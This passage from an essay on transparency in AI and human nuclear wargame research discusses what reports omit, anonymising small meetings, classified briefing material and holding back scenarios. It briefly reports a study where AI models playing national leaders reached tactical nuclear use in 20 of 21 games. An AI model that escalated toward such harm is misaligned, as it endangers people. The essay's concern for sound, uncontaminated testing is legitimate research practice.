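- The full scenario, briefing cards or prompts. IST promised its design documents but did not include them.
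- How many people supported and opposed each point described as agreed. The Federation of American Scientists' wording makes surveillance look less controversial than fail-safes.
- The unit behind each percentage, and its margin of error. Payne's share of games became a share of "the time", and the cyber wargame's rates of nuclear use came without uncertainty intervals.
- The role of the player or model. A simulated head of state became an adviser in PJ Media's headline.

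Researchers could also write the sentence they want journalists to quote. For Payne's study, it might read, "In 20 of 21 games between AI models playing national leaders, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use."

Officials may speak less freely if they know a transcript will be published, even without names, because colleagues can recognise their arguments. In a meeting of fifteen, the description "one submarine officer" may be enough to identify someone. Hosts of small meetings should use broad categories, such as "military" and "technical", and report how many participants dissented without saying which group they belonged to.

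Classification limits what researchers can publish. A briefing card that accurately copied a real warning display could show an enemy what American officers see and how to deceive them. Researchers with access to such material can publish a version with invented details and ask reviewers with security clearances to confirm that the changes do not affect the result.

Publishing a scenario can also spoil it for later use. Players who have read that the second move brings an invasion may save their forces for it, and organisers who want to invite the same officials back need them to be surprised. Developers may likewise train future language models on published games. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and a later model trained on those transcripts might repeat their strategies, which would look like a successful replication.

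Delaying publication solves much of this. Organisers can keep a scenario private until the series ends, while letting reviewers read it in confidence. For language models, they can hold back some scenarios for future tests. But they rarely need to delay publishing a headcount, the funder's name or the unit of a percentage, because these details would seldom expose a participant, a secret or the next move.
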